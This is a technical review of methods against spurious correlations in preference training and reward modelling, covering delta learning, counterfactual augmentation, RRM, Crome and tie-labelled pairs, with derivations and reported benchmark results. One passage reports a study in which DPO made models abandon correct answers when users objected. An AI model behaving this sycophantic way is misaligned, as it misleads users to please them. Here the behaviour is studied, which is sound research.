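Other researchers have got good results from pairs that resemble Stronger Preferred. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used one small model to write every chosen response and an even smaller one to write every rejected response, without edits or a judge. On these pairs they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed supervised tuning but not preference training, and measured its average score on 11 benchmarks.

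| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 |

Training on responses from the best pair of small models worked as well as training on a dataset for which GPT-4o had selected responses from much larger models. Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to train. Geng and colleagues conclude that in preference training, a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses, the "delta", even if neither is better than what it already writes. When GPT-4o labelled the same Qwen pairs, it chose the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9.

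They support this with a model of two teachers and a student, each of which classifies points using a list of weights. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. If $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines between the ideal weights and those of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, the student improves when

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

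where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. With $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ and a gap of 0.1 between the teachers, $s$ has to stay below 0.045. Geng and colleagues prove that it usually does when there are many dimensions, because unrelated errors hardly overlap. Their theorem also requires that training stop in time. But two language models may differ in a systematic habit, such as writing longer answers, that the student already has to excess. In that case $s$ could be large.

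An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how much training can amplify a small difference between chosen and rejected responses. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three such sections and the rejected one had two. The average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three sections on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1. Geng and colleagues present the result as evidence that a model can go beyond its training data in a useful direction, but it can evidently do the same with a confounded difference.

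### What could reconcile the results

Stronger Preferred lowered accuracy and delta learning raised it, although both use fresh responses from a stronger and a weaker model. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

The most obvious difference is the starting model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had not yet had any preference training and had a lot to gain from it, whereas Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through it. When Geng and colleagues trained the similar Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs from weaker models, its average rose only from 63.9 to 64.5, far less than the 6.2 points Tülu gained. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses was still clearly useful, since supervised tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 56.1.

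The strength of the two models that write the responses also matters. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Tülu's performance rose with the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses until that difference reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made Tülu worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid text much better than its own. In Stronger Preferred, the model being trained writes the rejected responses, so training likewise steers it away from text that was often good.

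The models that write the responses in delta learning also come from one family and may have similar habits, while GPT-4 Turbo and Llama come from different families. For safety training, *More is Less* (2025) used pairs much like Stronger Preferred, with GPT-4o's responses as chosen and the model's own as rejected. A linear classifier easily separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones, and the training failed to make the model safe. When the pairs instead came from a reward model's ranking of the model's own responses, the two groups overlapped more and safety improved.

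Even writers from one family can be too easy to tell apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider an observer who sees only whether each response has some attribute $f$, such as headings, and guesses which response was chosen. If a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones have it, the best such guess is right with probability

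$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model writes the chosen responses and uses headings in 70% of them, while the smaller model uses headings in 30% of the rejected ones, headings alone are enough to identify the chosen response 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs does not change this. If the larger model also puts answers in a box more often in mathematics and less often elsewhere, the two gaps may cancel in the overall average, but a model that recognizes mathematics can still use both. Drawing the responses from many models weakens the link between headings and being chosen, because the response from the model that uses more headings is then sometimes rejected.

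Their experiments are consistent with this. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.80 points on average from its original preference data, in which a language model judged responses from many models. It lost 0.14 points on average when pairs of fixed models wrote the responses to the same prompts. The original data had a judge as well as more writers, but adding writers without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested.

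The contradiction with Geng and colleagues remains, since they matched the results of OLMo 2's original data when they trained the 7-billion-parameter version on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. The difference may come from the choice of models that wrote the responses, the size of the trained model, or training details unrelated to preferences. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy fell after DPO on pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. The cause was probably a mechanism that spreads work evenly among the model's components, because accuracy stopped falling once the developers switched it off during DPO.

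Some developers combine the two kinds of data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later model in the OLMo series, pairs from two fixed models and pairs judged by a GPT model improved different skills, and using both gave the best results. The chosen response in the unfiltered data was often the longer one, so the developers also controlled for length.

Curci and colleagues derive their formula for responses written independently, but it also holds without that assumption, so it applies to CLAIR. An observer has to guess when both responses have the attribute or neither does, so the observer's accuracy depends only on how often chosen and rejected responses have it. If a reviser adds a friendly remark to 30% of the responses and never removes one, an observer who looks only for the remark can identify the chosen response 65% of the time, however little else has changed. Revising reduces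 the number of attributes with such a gap, because the chosen response keeps much of the original text. But any habit the reviser keeps despite the instruction to change little still shifts the chosen response in the same direction in every pair where it appears.

A behavior may also pass to the trained model without being visible in any single pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. When the model was trained only on the pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate reached 35%, and when the labels of those pairs were reversed, it fell to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Yet only 11 examples in the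 whole dataset contained a user's factual correction, and in those the user was typically asking for something the first response had missed.

Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models tend to be more capable and more likely to give in, so a developer who picks the stronger writer for its accuracy also gets its tendency to give in. Supervised tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. APO-zero and APO-down raised it at least as much as DPO, so the loss that worked best for CLAIR does not protect against this kind of confounding. Blank and colleagues did not test revised pairs. A revision keeps much of the student's own text and might transfer less of the stronger model's character, but GPT-4 Turbo's edits in CLAIR are all on the chosen side, the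 arrangement that transferred the trait in their experiments.

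## Training on counterfactually augmented data

CLAIR lets the reviser decide what to improve. Counterfactual augmentation instead targets a chosen attribute. Someone edits a text to change that attribute, labels the result according to the edit, and adds it to the ordinary training data. Researchers first tried this on text classifiers, with mixed results, and later on reward models.

### Edited reviews and sentence pairs

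Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced the method in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews with as few changes as possible. If most horror films in a dataset get bad reviews, a classifier can learn to treat "horror" as a negative word. Once the revised reviews are added, each review of a horror film has a nearly identical counterpart with the opposite label, so the word no longer predicts the label.

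Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the revised ones, and vice versa. Those trained on both did almost as well on each set as classifiers trained on that set alone. The classifiers trained only on the originals had evidently learned shortcuts. But the revised test reviews came from the same procedure as the revised training reviews, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

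The team also applied the method to natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves the question open. Workers edited about 1,700 examples from the SNLI dataset, and the originals and edits together came to about 8,300.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared this set with an equally large set of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They trained the language model RoBERTa on each and tested it on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from more varied sources. Both sets gave better accuracy than the 1,700 originals alone, but the edited set did no better than the ordinary one. This may be because an edited example repeats most of its original, which makes the set less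 varied. The edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set. If workers take as long to edit an example as to write a new one, as other research had found, Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

Models trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the hypothesis's truth. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) reported a score of 49.6% on this test after training on edited data, compared with 57.5% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. They also found a likely cause: contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses containing a negation word, and editing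 made it more common still. Workers often inserted "not" because it is an easy way to make a true sentence false, and this strengthened the shortcut that the edits should have removed.

### Why editing one feature can hide another

Suppose the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. One worker could make the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking", and another could change "two" to "three". Joshi and He argue that a classifier trained on verb edits like the first learns to rely on verbs and neglects numbers, although both matter.

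To test this, they sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, each half originals and half edits of a single type. The columns show accuracy on test sets made with different types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
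| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved results on tests of that type and worsened them on the others. Edits that replace whole phrases, a broader type, transferred better to other tests. When Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose. In a separate comparison, edited data gave better results than ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, which suggests that workers soon run out of new kinds of edit.

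A linear classifier shows the mechanism. Suppose an example has label $y$ (1 or −1) and two quality features, $q_1$ and $q_2$. The editor changes $q_1$ and flips the label, but leaves $q_2$ alone. Averaged over the original and its edited copy, the product of the label and the second feature is

$$\tfrac12\big(y\,q_2 + (-y)\,q_2\big) = 0$$

The second feature no longer predicts the label, and the best linear classifier gives it zero weight, exactly as it does with a spurious feature. The classifier may then do worse than one trained without any edits. In a case where quality and spurious features are equally informative, Joshi and He derive that this happens if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the quality signal. (Working from their definitions gives a threshold of one half, but the argument is the same.)

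Preference pairs work a little differently. An edited pair gives no evidence about a feature that the edit doesn't change, but training on the pair can still lower that feature's weight indirectly, as the following invented example shows.

In a set of ordinary pairs, let the differences in accuracy and completeness each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let annotators give each a weight of 0.5. Trained on these pairs alone, a linear reward model recovers both weights. Now add an equal number of edited pairs in which only accuracy differs, by one unit, and the more accurate response always wins. With $\beta = 1$, the equilibrium condition from the mathematics section becomes

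$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} w = \begin{pmatrix} 1.375\\ 0.375\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight on accuracy rises to 1.36 and the weight on completeness falls to 0.07. (The exact logistic loss gives roughly 1.8 and 0.1 if the differences are normally distributed.) The edited pairs raise the weight on accuracy until it accounts for nearly all the choices in the ordinary pairs too, including those based on completeness. If accuracy and completeness were uncorrelated, the weight on completeness would stay at 0.5. Adding edited pairs for completeness would also help preserve its weight, so an editor should make pairs for every quality that matters.

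The problem does not always occur. Joshi and He also tested a dataset of yes-or-no questions in which only 683 of 9,427 training examples were edited. Training on edits that replaced words raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.8% on tests with changed quantities.

Larger edits are another way to add variety. For *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) kept the main nouns of a film review and had a language model write a new sentence around them with the opposite sentiment. Training on these looser rewrites beat training on two kinds of automated minimal edit on nearly every test, and beat the human edits on most tests outside film reviews. Some of the minimal edits had not changed the sentiment. For example, one review said sarcastically that it was "amazing" the makers dared to call their film *Wuthering Heights*. One program replaced "amazing" with "unimpressive", which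 left the review negative. However, Howard and colleagues found that a fairly high similarity to the original was still important for the looser rewrites.

### Shuffling responses across prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (robust reward model), recombine the prompts and responses already in a dataset, without editing them. Their causal graph has two paths from a pair of responses to the label. One runs through a contextual signal, which depends on both the prompt and the responses and measures which response better serves the request. The other runs through an artifact, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase, which depends only on the responses. They want a reward model that uses only the contextual signal.

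For each prompt, the team draws two other prompts at random, along with their chosen and rejected responses. The original prompt then has six candidate responses, two of its own and four from the other prompts. These form 15 pairs, 14 of them new. The example labels below use the egg question from the start of this report and a second prompt about repotting a cactus.

| Responses shown with the egg question | Label | Pairs of this type |
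|---|---|---|
| The egg answer with the correct time, and the one that says four minutes | The correct one wins, as before | 1 |
| The four-minute egg answer, and a long, well-formatted answer about the cactus | The egg answer wins | 8 |
| The chosen and the rejected answer about the cactus | Tie | 6 |

Although the four-minute answer is wrong, it is preferred to the cactus answer because Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still an acceptable reply to its own prompt. Singhal and colleagues tried random pairing, a simpler version of the same idea.

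The eight mixed pairs weaken the link between artifacts and preference. The winner was originally a chosen response in four of them and a rejected response in the other four, and the same is true of the loser. Over the whole dataset, winners and losers in these pairs therefore have the same average length and amount of bold text. With the original pair included, the average length gap is one ninth of what it was. The six ties penalize any difference in score between two off-topic responses.

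Liu and colleagues present a proof that the artifact has no causal effect on the label in the augmented data. It is more accurate to say that the new pairs dilute the effect, since the original pairs are still in the data and their chosen responses are as long as before.

Fourteen new pairs for every original would be too many, and most would be easy. The team took a random half and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Including the 700,000 original pairs, the final data had 2.4 million. The filter tends to keep pairs that the ordinary model misjudged because of an artifact, such as the length of an answer to the wrong question. That may be why chosen responses in the final data were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones, whereas the chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs.

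### What RRM changed

The ordinary reward model and RRM both started from Gemma 2 9B. They read two responses together and output which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. RRM averaged 84.2% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary model. It was more accurate on the difficult chat comparisons (65.6% vs. 51.5%) and on safety (83.9% vs. 78.5%), but less accurate on reasoning (90.6% vs. 94.6%).

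The team then used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt and trained a policy on those pairs with DPO. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, with and without its length correction. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Reward model | Corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
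| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM's policy wrote much shorter responses than the ordinary policy and won slightly more often even without a correction for length, which is good evidence that it lost little of value. ODIN, which targets length alone, cut length further but won less often. The ties made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the mixed pairs, though some of it may also have come from longer training, because each model made one pass through its data and RRM had more than three times as many pairs.

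In another experiment, Liu and colleagues planted an artifact by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, and retrained both reward models. They then added the phrase at random to a policy's responses and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary model chose responses with the phrase more often than RRM did.

### Artifacts that depend on the prompt

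The planted phrase is an ideal target for RRM because it is the same whatever the prompt, whereas agreement with the user depends on the prompt. Suppose a user calls modern art lazy, and the chosen response agrees while the rejected one politely objects. If both are attached to the egg question, neither agrees with anything the user has said, so training on a tie between them doesn't teach the reward model to ignore agreement. In the causal graph, agreement is part of the contextual signal, which RRM is designed to keep. RRM would therefore largely fail to remove a sycophantic preference in the original data.

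The mixed pairs also introduce their own confounded difference. The egg answer always mentions eggs and the cactus answer does not, so a reward model can get these pairs right by matching words in the response to words in the prompt. A model that did this would also give a high score to a response that merely repeats the question. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning accuracy fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. Another possibility is that a model learns little about whether a proof or program is correct from pairs decided by topic.

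For unsafe prompts, the labelling rule can give the wrong label. If the rejected response contains instructions for making a weapon, the rule labels it as better than a harmless answer about cacti, or even a refusal taken from another prompt.

### Raising and lowering one quality at a time

Crome, the method Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combines edited pairs with borrowed prompts and does not need a list of spurious features. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a prompt with its two responses and names five attributes that a good answer should have. It then rewrites the chosen response to be worse on one attribute, or the rejected response to be better on one, with instructions to preserve everything else.

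One of their examples starts with a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The chosen response explains how each cause warms the planet and adds that there are others. The rejected one leaves out most of the explanation and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that isn't there. Gemini named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes. Three kinds of new pair follow:

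- To degrade accuracy, the model rewrote the chosen response so that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and global warming has one major cause. The original wins against this version.
- To upgrade accuracy, it added to the rejected response that the gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more sunlight. The new version wins against the original.
- For a neutral pair, the method takes two existing answers, such as the accurate table and its degraded copy, and attaches them to an unrelated question. With the egg question, neither is any use, so the label is a tie.

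The degraded table is a fairly clean edit that replaces true statements with false ones and leaves nearly everything else intact. The upgraded table is less clean because it is also longer than the original and omits the stray reference to Table 1. The model reduced clarity by deleting the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, which reduced completeness just as much.

The neutral pairs should compensate for such side effects. Suppose that an upgrade adds one unit of completeness and, unavoidably, one unit of length. Upgraded pairs alone can't show which of the two mattered. Now add the same number of neutral pairs. Both responses are equally incomplete as answers to the new question, so only their length differs, and the label is a tie. A tie contributes to the left side of the equilibrium condition but not the right, because neither response wins:

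$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\right] w = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is a weight of 2 on completeness and 0 on length.

This works because a linear model has to give length the same weight whether or not a response is relevant. A neural network could instead learn to ignore length in off-topic responses and reward it in relevant ones, which would fit every neutral pair perfectly. Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing this when they explain that neutral pairs teach a model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers. In practice, a reward model mostly compares relevant answers with each other, so it would still reward bullet points. RRM could fail in the same way, although its shorter responses suggest that real networks carry over at least some of what they learn from off-topic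 responses to relevant ones.

In their theoretical analysis, errors in the learned reward depend mainly on the number of quality attributes and only weakly on the number of spurious ones. The analysis is inconclusive, though, because it assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one, and the neutral pairs are there because edits to quality attributes do change spurious ones.

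### Crome's results and ablations

The team trained reward models on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They filtered the new pairs as RRM did, which left a training set about 3.5 times the size of the original. They tested the models on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which applies changes such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks to RewardBench examples. Its makers had not released reWordBench, so the team rebuilt it from the published description. These results are for Gemma 2 9B, which again compared two responses at a time.

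| Reward model | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes almost entirely from safety and reasoning. On difficult chat comparisons, it trailed RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and reward model type tested. In these experiments, RRM raised reasoning scores and lowered safety scores. Liu and colleagues had found the reverse, so RRM's effect on a category seems to depend on the training data.

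On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model, at 74.0% against 74.6%. A model that no longer uses shortcuts would likely lose a little accuracy on data similar to its training data, where those shortcuts still work.

Dropping the neutral pairs made Crome less robust. The paper also tested two ways of creating neutral pairs by rewriting. In one, a language model paraphrased a response. In the other, it gave a rejected response the content of the chosen one but kept the rejected response's style. Every version with neutral pairs did better than the version without them. Using unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, and the rewrites that matched content gave the best result on reWordBench. Neutral pairs mattered much less in RRM, perhaps because its other pairs are already balanced and contain no side effects of editing.

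Part of Crome's advantage probably comes from Gemini, because a reward model trained on Gemini's accurate and inaccurate versions of an answer also learns some of the information Gemini used to write them. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma 3 27B, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editing model's knowledge. That is reasonable, but Gemma 3 27B is also larger and newer than the model it helped to train. A fairer test would have the same editing model improve and damage responses without naming attributes.

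The team generated several responses and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, rather than training policies on the rewards. When each reward model chose from 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45.5% of cases, preferred RRM's in 22.0%, and called the rest ties. On harmful prompts, the chosen responses complied 32.2% of the time with Crome and 32.5% with RRM when there were two to choose from, and 39.4% and 41.7% when there were 32. Choosing from more responses therefore increased harmful compliance under both reward models, though by less under Crome.

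### Who chooses the attributes and who checks the edits

Some methods start from a list of suspected biases. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim et al., 2025) targets only length. Its method separates length from content by generating pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. *OffsetBias* (2024), a preference dataset, targets six biases, including length, that its creators had found in models used as judges. The fix in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also started from named attributes. Such lists are easy to inspect, but they can't cover a bias that nobody has noticed, such as Skywork-V2-8B's preference for redundant spacing.

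RRM replaces the list with a general rule that anything independent of the prompt is an artifact. This rule is too broad, because readers value some qualities, such as clear grammar, in an answer to any question. Crome uses a language model, rather than the original annotators, to list what counts as quality for each prompt, so the same attribute can be a criterion for one prompt but not another. Format, for example, is a sensible criterion when the user has asked for a table. But if the language model overrates tables in general, it will list format too often, and the edited pairs will train the reward model to overrate tables too.

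Crome also uses a language model to check that each edit noticeably changed the intended attribute and changed nothing else. In the global warming example, the checker passed nine of the ten edits, including the one that improved accuracy but also removed the reference to Table 1, and the one that was meant to reduce clarity but mostly removed content. It failed only the attempt to make the rejected response more concise. Human checkers might be stricter, but Crome initially generates about ten edited versions of each original pair, so human review would be expensive.

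An imperfect edit does less damage if its side effects appear in both chosen and rejected responses. In CLAIR, the editing model's wording appears only in chosen responses, and in the repair from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* it appears only in rejected ones. Crome puts edited text on both sides, since upgraded responses are chosen and degraded ones are rejected. This should balance habits that the editor shows in every rewrite, such as a favourite phrase, but not habits that depend on the direction of the edit. If the editor lengthens responses whenever it improves them and shortens them whenever it degrades them, the longer response is chosen both times.

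## Training on pairs labelled as equally good

An editor who improves a response often makes it longer too, and the label on the edited pair doesn't distinguish the two changes. A pair of equally good responses avoids this problem because any difference in length comes without a difference in quality. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, by Moya and colleagues, proposes collecting such pairs, called ties, in which the responses differ in other respects. The method randomly marks one response in each tie as chosen and adds the ties to the ordinary training pairs, leaving the DPO loss unchanged. RRM and Crome also use ties, but mostly between responses that don't answer the prompt, whereas here both responses are proper answers.

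### What a coin flip does to the score

Two responses to the egg question both give the correct time. One also opens with "Good question, and an easy one to get right!", and we assume the greeting makes it neither better nor worse. The margin $m$ is now the score of the response with the greeting minus the score of the other.

| Margin | Loss if the greeting wins | Loss if the greeting loses | Average |
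|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |

A model that favours the greeting gains a little when the coin agrees with it and loses much more when the coin disagrees. The average loss,

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

is therefore lowest at a margin of zero. In the log-linear model, the margin is $\beta\, w\cdot d$. The quality features are equal, so only the spurious part $d_s$ of the feature difference is left, and $m = \beta\, w_s\cdot d_s$. The model can bring this margin to zero only by changing its spurious weights. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues derive the gradient with respect to those weights:

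$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\, d_s$$

The gradient with respect to the quality weights is zero. At a margin of 2, a coin flip in favour of the greeting raises its weight with an update scaled by 0.12, and a flip against it lowers the weight with an update scaled by 0.88, so the weight falls on average.

The gradient also vanishes at zero and changes sign below it, so training moves a model that penalises greetings back towards neutrality. Pairs that always put the attribute in the rejected response keep pushing the model against it, even past zero, which may be why the repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* overcorrected for lists.

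### How far the spurious weight falls

Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training set and $1-\alpha$ the share of ties. Because of the coin flips, the average feature difference in a tie is zero. Ties therefore add to the second moments in the equilibrium condition from the mathematics section but not to the means:

$$\big(\alpha\,\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma^{\mathrm{tie}}\big)\, w = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu$$

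The only nonzero entries of $\Sigma^{\mathrm{tie}}$ belong to spurious features. Dividing both sides by $\alpha$ shows that ties have the same effect as a penalty on the spurious weights alone. In the earlier example, by contrast, an ordinary penalty on all weights moved some weight from quality to length.

Moya and colleagues give a bound for the case where the spurious features vary equally and independently of each other, in the ordinary pairs and in the ties:

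$$\frac{\|w_s^{\mathrm{mix}}\|}{\|w_s\|} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here $w_s$ contains the spurious weights after training on ordinary pairs alone, and $w_s^{\mathrm{mix}}$ those after training on the mixture. The average squared difference in each spurious feature is $\lambda_0$ in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in ties. With 25% ties and $\sigma^2 = \lambda_0$, the bound is 0.75, so the spurious weight falls by at least a quarter. With the same share of ties and $\sigma^2 = 5\lambda_0$, the bound is $0.75/(0.75+1.25) = 0.375$. The proof also assumes that mixing in ties does not strengthen the combined effect of mean bias and leakage. Eliminating the quality weights from the equilibrium condition shows that this assumption always holds for ties of this kind within the linear approximation.

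The actual fall can be much larger than the bound. In the earlier two-feature example where annotators rewarded quality and length equally, both weights settled at 0.56. Suppose that ties now make up 25% of the data and differ in length as much as ordinary pairs do. The condition becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1.33\end{pmatrix} w = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the solution is 0.77 for quality and 0.29 for length. The weight on length has nearly halved, and the weight on quality has risen because quality now has to explain choices that length explained before. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear simulation. As the share of ties grew, the quality weights moved about 80% of the way to the values they would have had without any spurious features in the data.

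When annotators judge only quality and the model can measure it, the final weight on length is zero with or without ties. Ties would still help a run that stops early, because they separate length from quality. At time 20 in the earlier table, they would reduce the weight on length from 0.18 to 0.13.

### A small network and a choice of hotels

To test ties beyond linear models, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on items described by quality features and spurious ones. A fixed random network mixed the two, so the trained network never received them separately. In the training data, the spurious features closely followed a hidden quality value that determined the preferences. The main test reversed this relationship.

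When trained only on ordinary pairs, the network was right on about 25% of the reversed test pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to about 70% with the larger training sets but changed little with the smallest ones. Adding ties did not lower accuracy on data like the training set.

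The plateau is consistent with the theorem that more data of the same kind can leave a spurious weight in place. The quality features in this experiment are noisy, so the spurious features contain extra information about the hidden quality value, and a model that predicts the labels well should use them. The researchers also made the ties as helpful as possible. Each tie paired an item with a copy whose spurious features had the opposite sign, and the test reversed those same features.

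In the language model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to recommend one of two hotels to a user based on their descriptions. A score calculated from price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, did not affect this score but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data. Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with about 2,100 ties added, which made up 30% of the larger set.

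The experiment compared two kinds of tie. Both paired nearly equal hotels and labelled them at random. In high-contrast ties, one hotel received the best values of all seven spurious attributes and the other the worst. In low-contrast ties, the seven attributes followed the hotels' scores as usual, so the two hotels also had similar lobbies and staff numbers. One version mixed the two.

| Ties added | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
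|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Low contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 10% high contrast, the rest low | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| High contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy under reversal from 64% to 87% without lowering accuracy on data like the training set. The low-contrast ties control for the extra data, since both sets add the same number of pairs. They raised accuracy to 77%, so the contrast itself accounts for about 10 of the 23 points. Moya and colleagues attribute the other 13 to weak regularization from the random labels and to small differences between the hotels. Adding 2,100 more ordinary pairs would have been a more direct control, although the small network's plateau suggests that they would have helped little.

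Contrast made almost no difference when the test removed the correlation instead of reversing it, and the models trained on the three sets of ties all scored between 82% and 84%. The model trained on high-contrast ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which seems odd if it still relied on spurious attributes.

This can happen if, for example, a model gives a hotel's true score a weight of 1 and the seven attributes together a weight of 0.5. Under exact reversal, the attributes cancel half of every difference in the true score, but the model still ranks the better hotel higher. If the attributes are random, they sometimes outweigh a small difference in the true score and reverse the choice. A model can therefore score well under reversal and still rely considerably on the spurious attributes. A model that ignored all seven should score about the same on all three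 tests, but the model trained with high-contrast ties ranged from 83% to 92%.

A modest share of ties produced much of the effect. In a separate run that varied this share, accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% without ties to about 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half.

### Choosing which ties to train on

Ties differ in how much they change a model. If the model already gives both responses the same score, the margin is zero and so is the average gradient. For example, if a model ignores greetings but favours long responses, another thousand ties that differ only in a greeting would teach it nothing, but a few that differ in length would help.

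In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues work out which ties reduce spurious reliance most. They first train a model on ordinary pairs alone. They measure its reliance by the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margin, $w_s^{\top}\Sigma_{ss}w_s$, leaving out the factor $\beta$. They then estimate how much adding a given tie would lower this quantity. The estimate is a product of two factors:

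- The size of the gradient, which grows with the margin on the tie.
- The direction of the resulting change in the weights, after the model has readjusted its quality weights to keep fitting the ordinary pairs.

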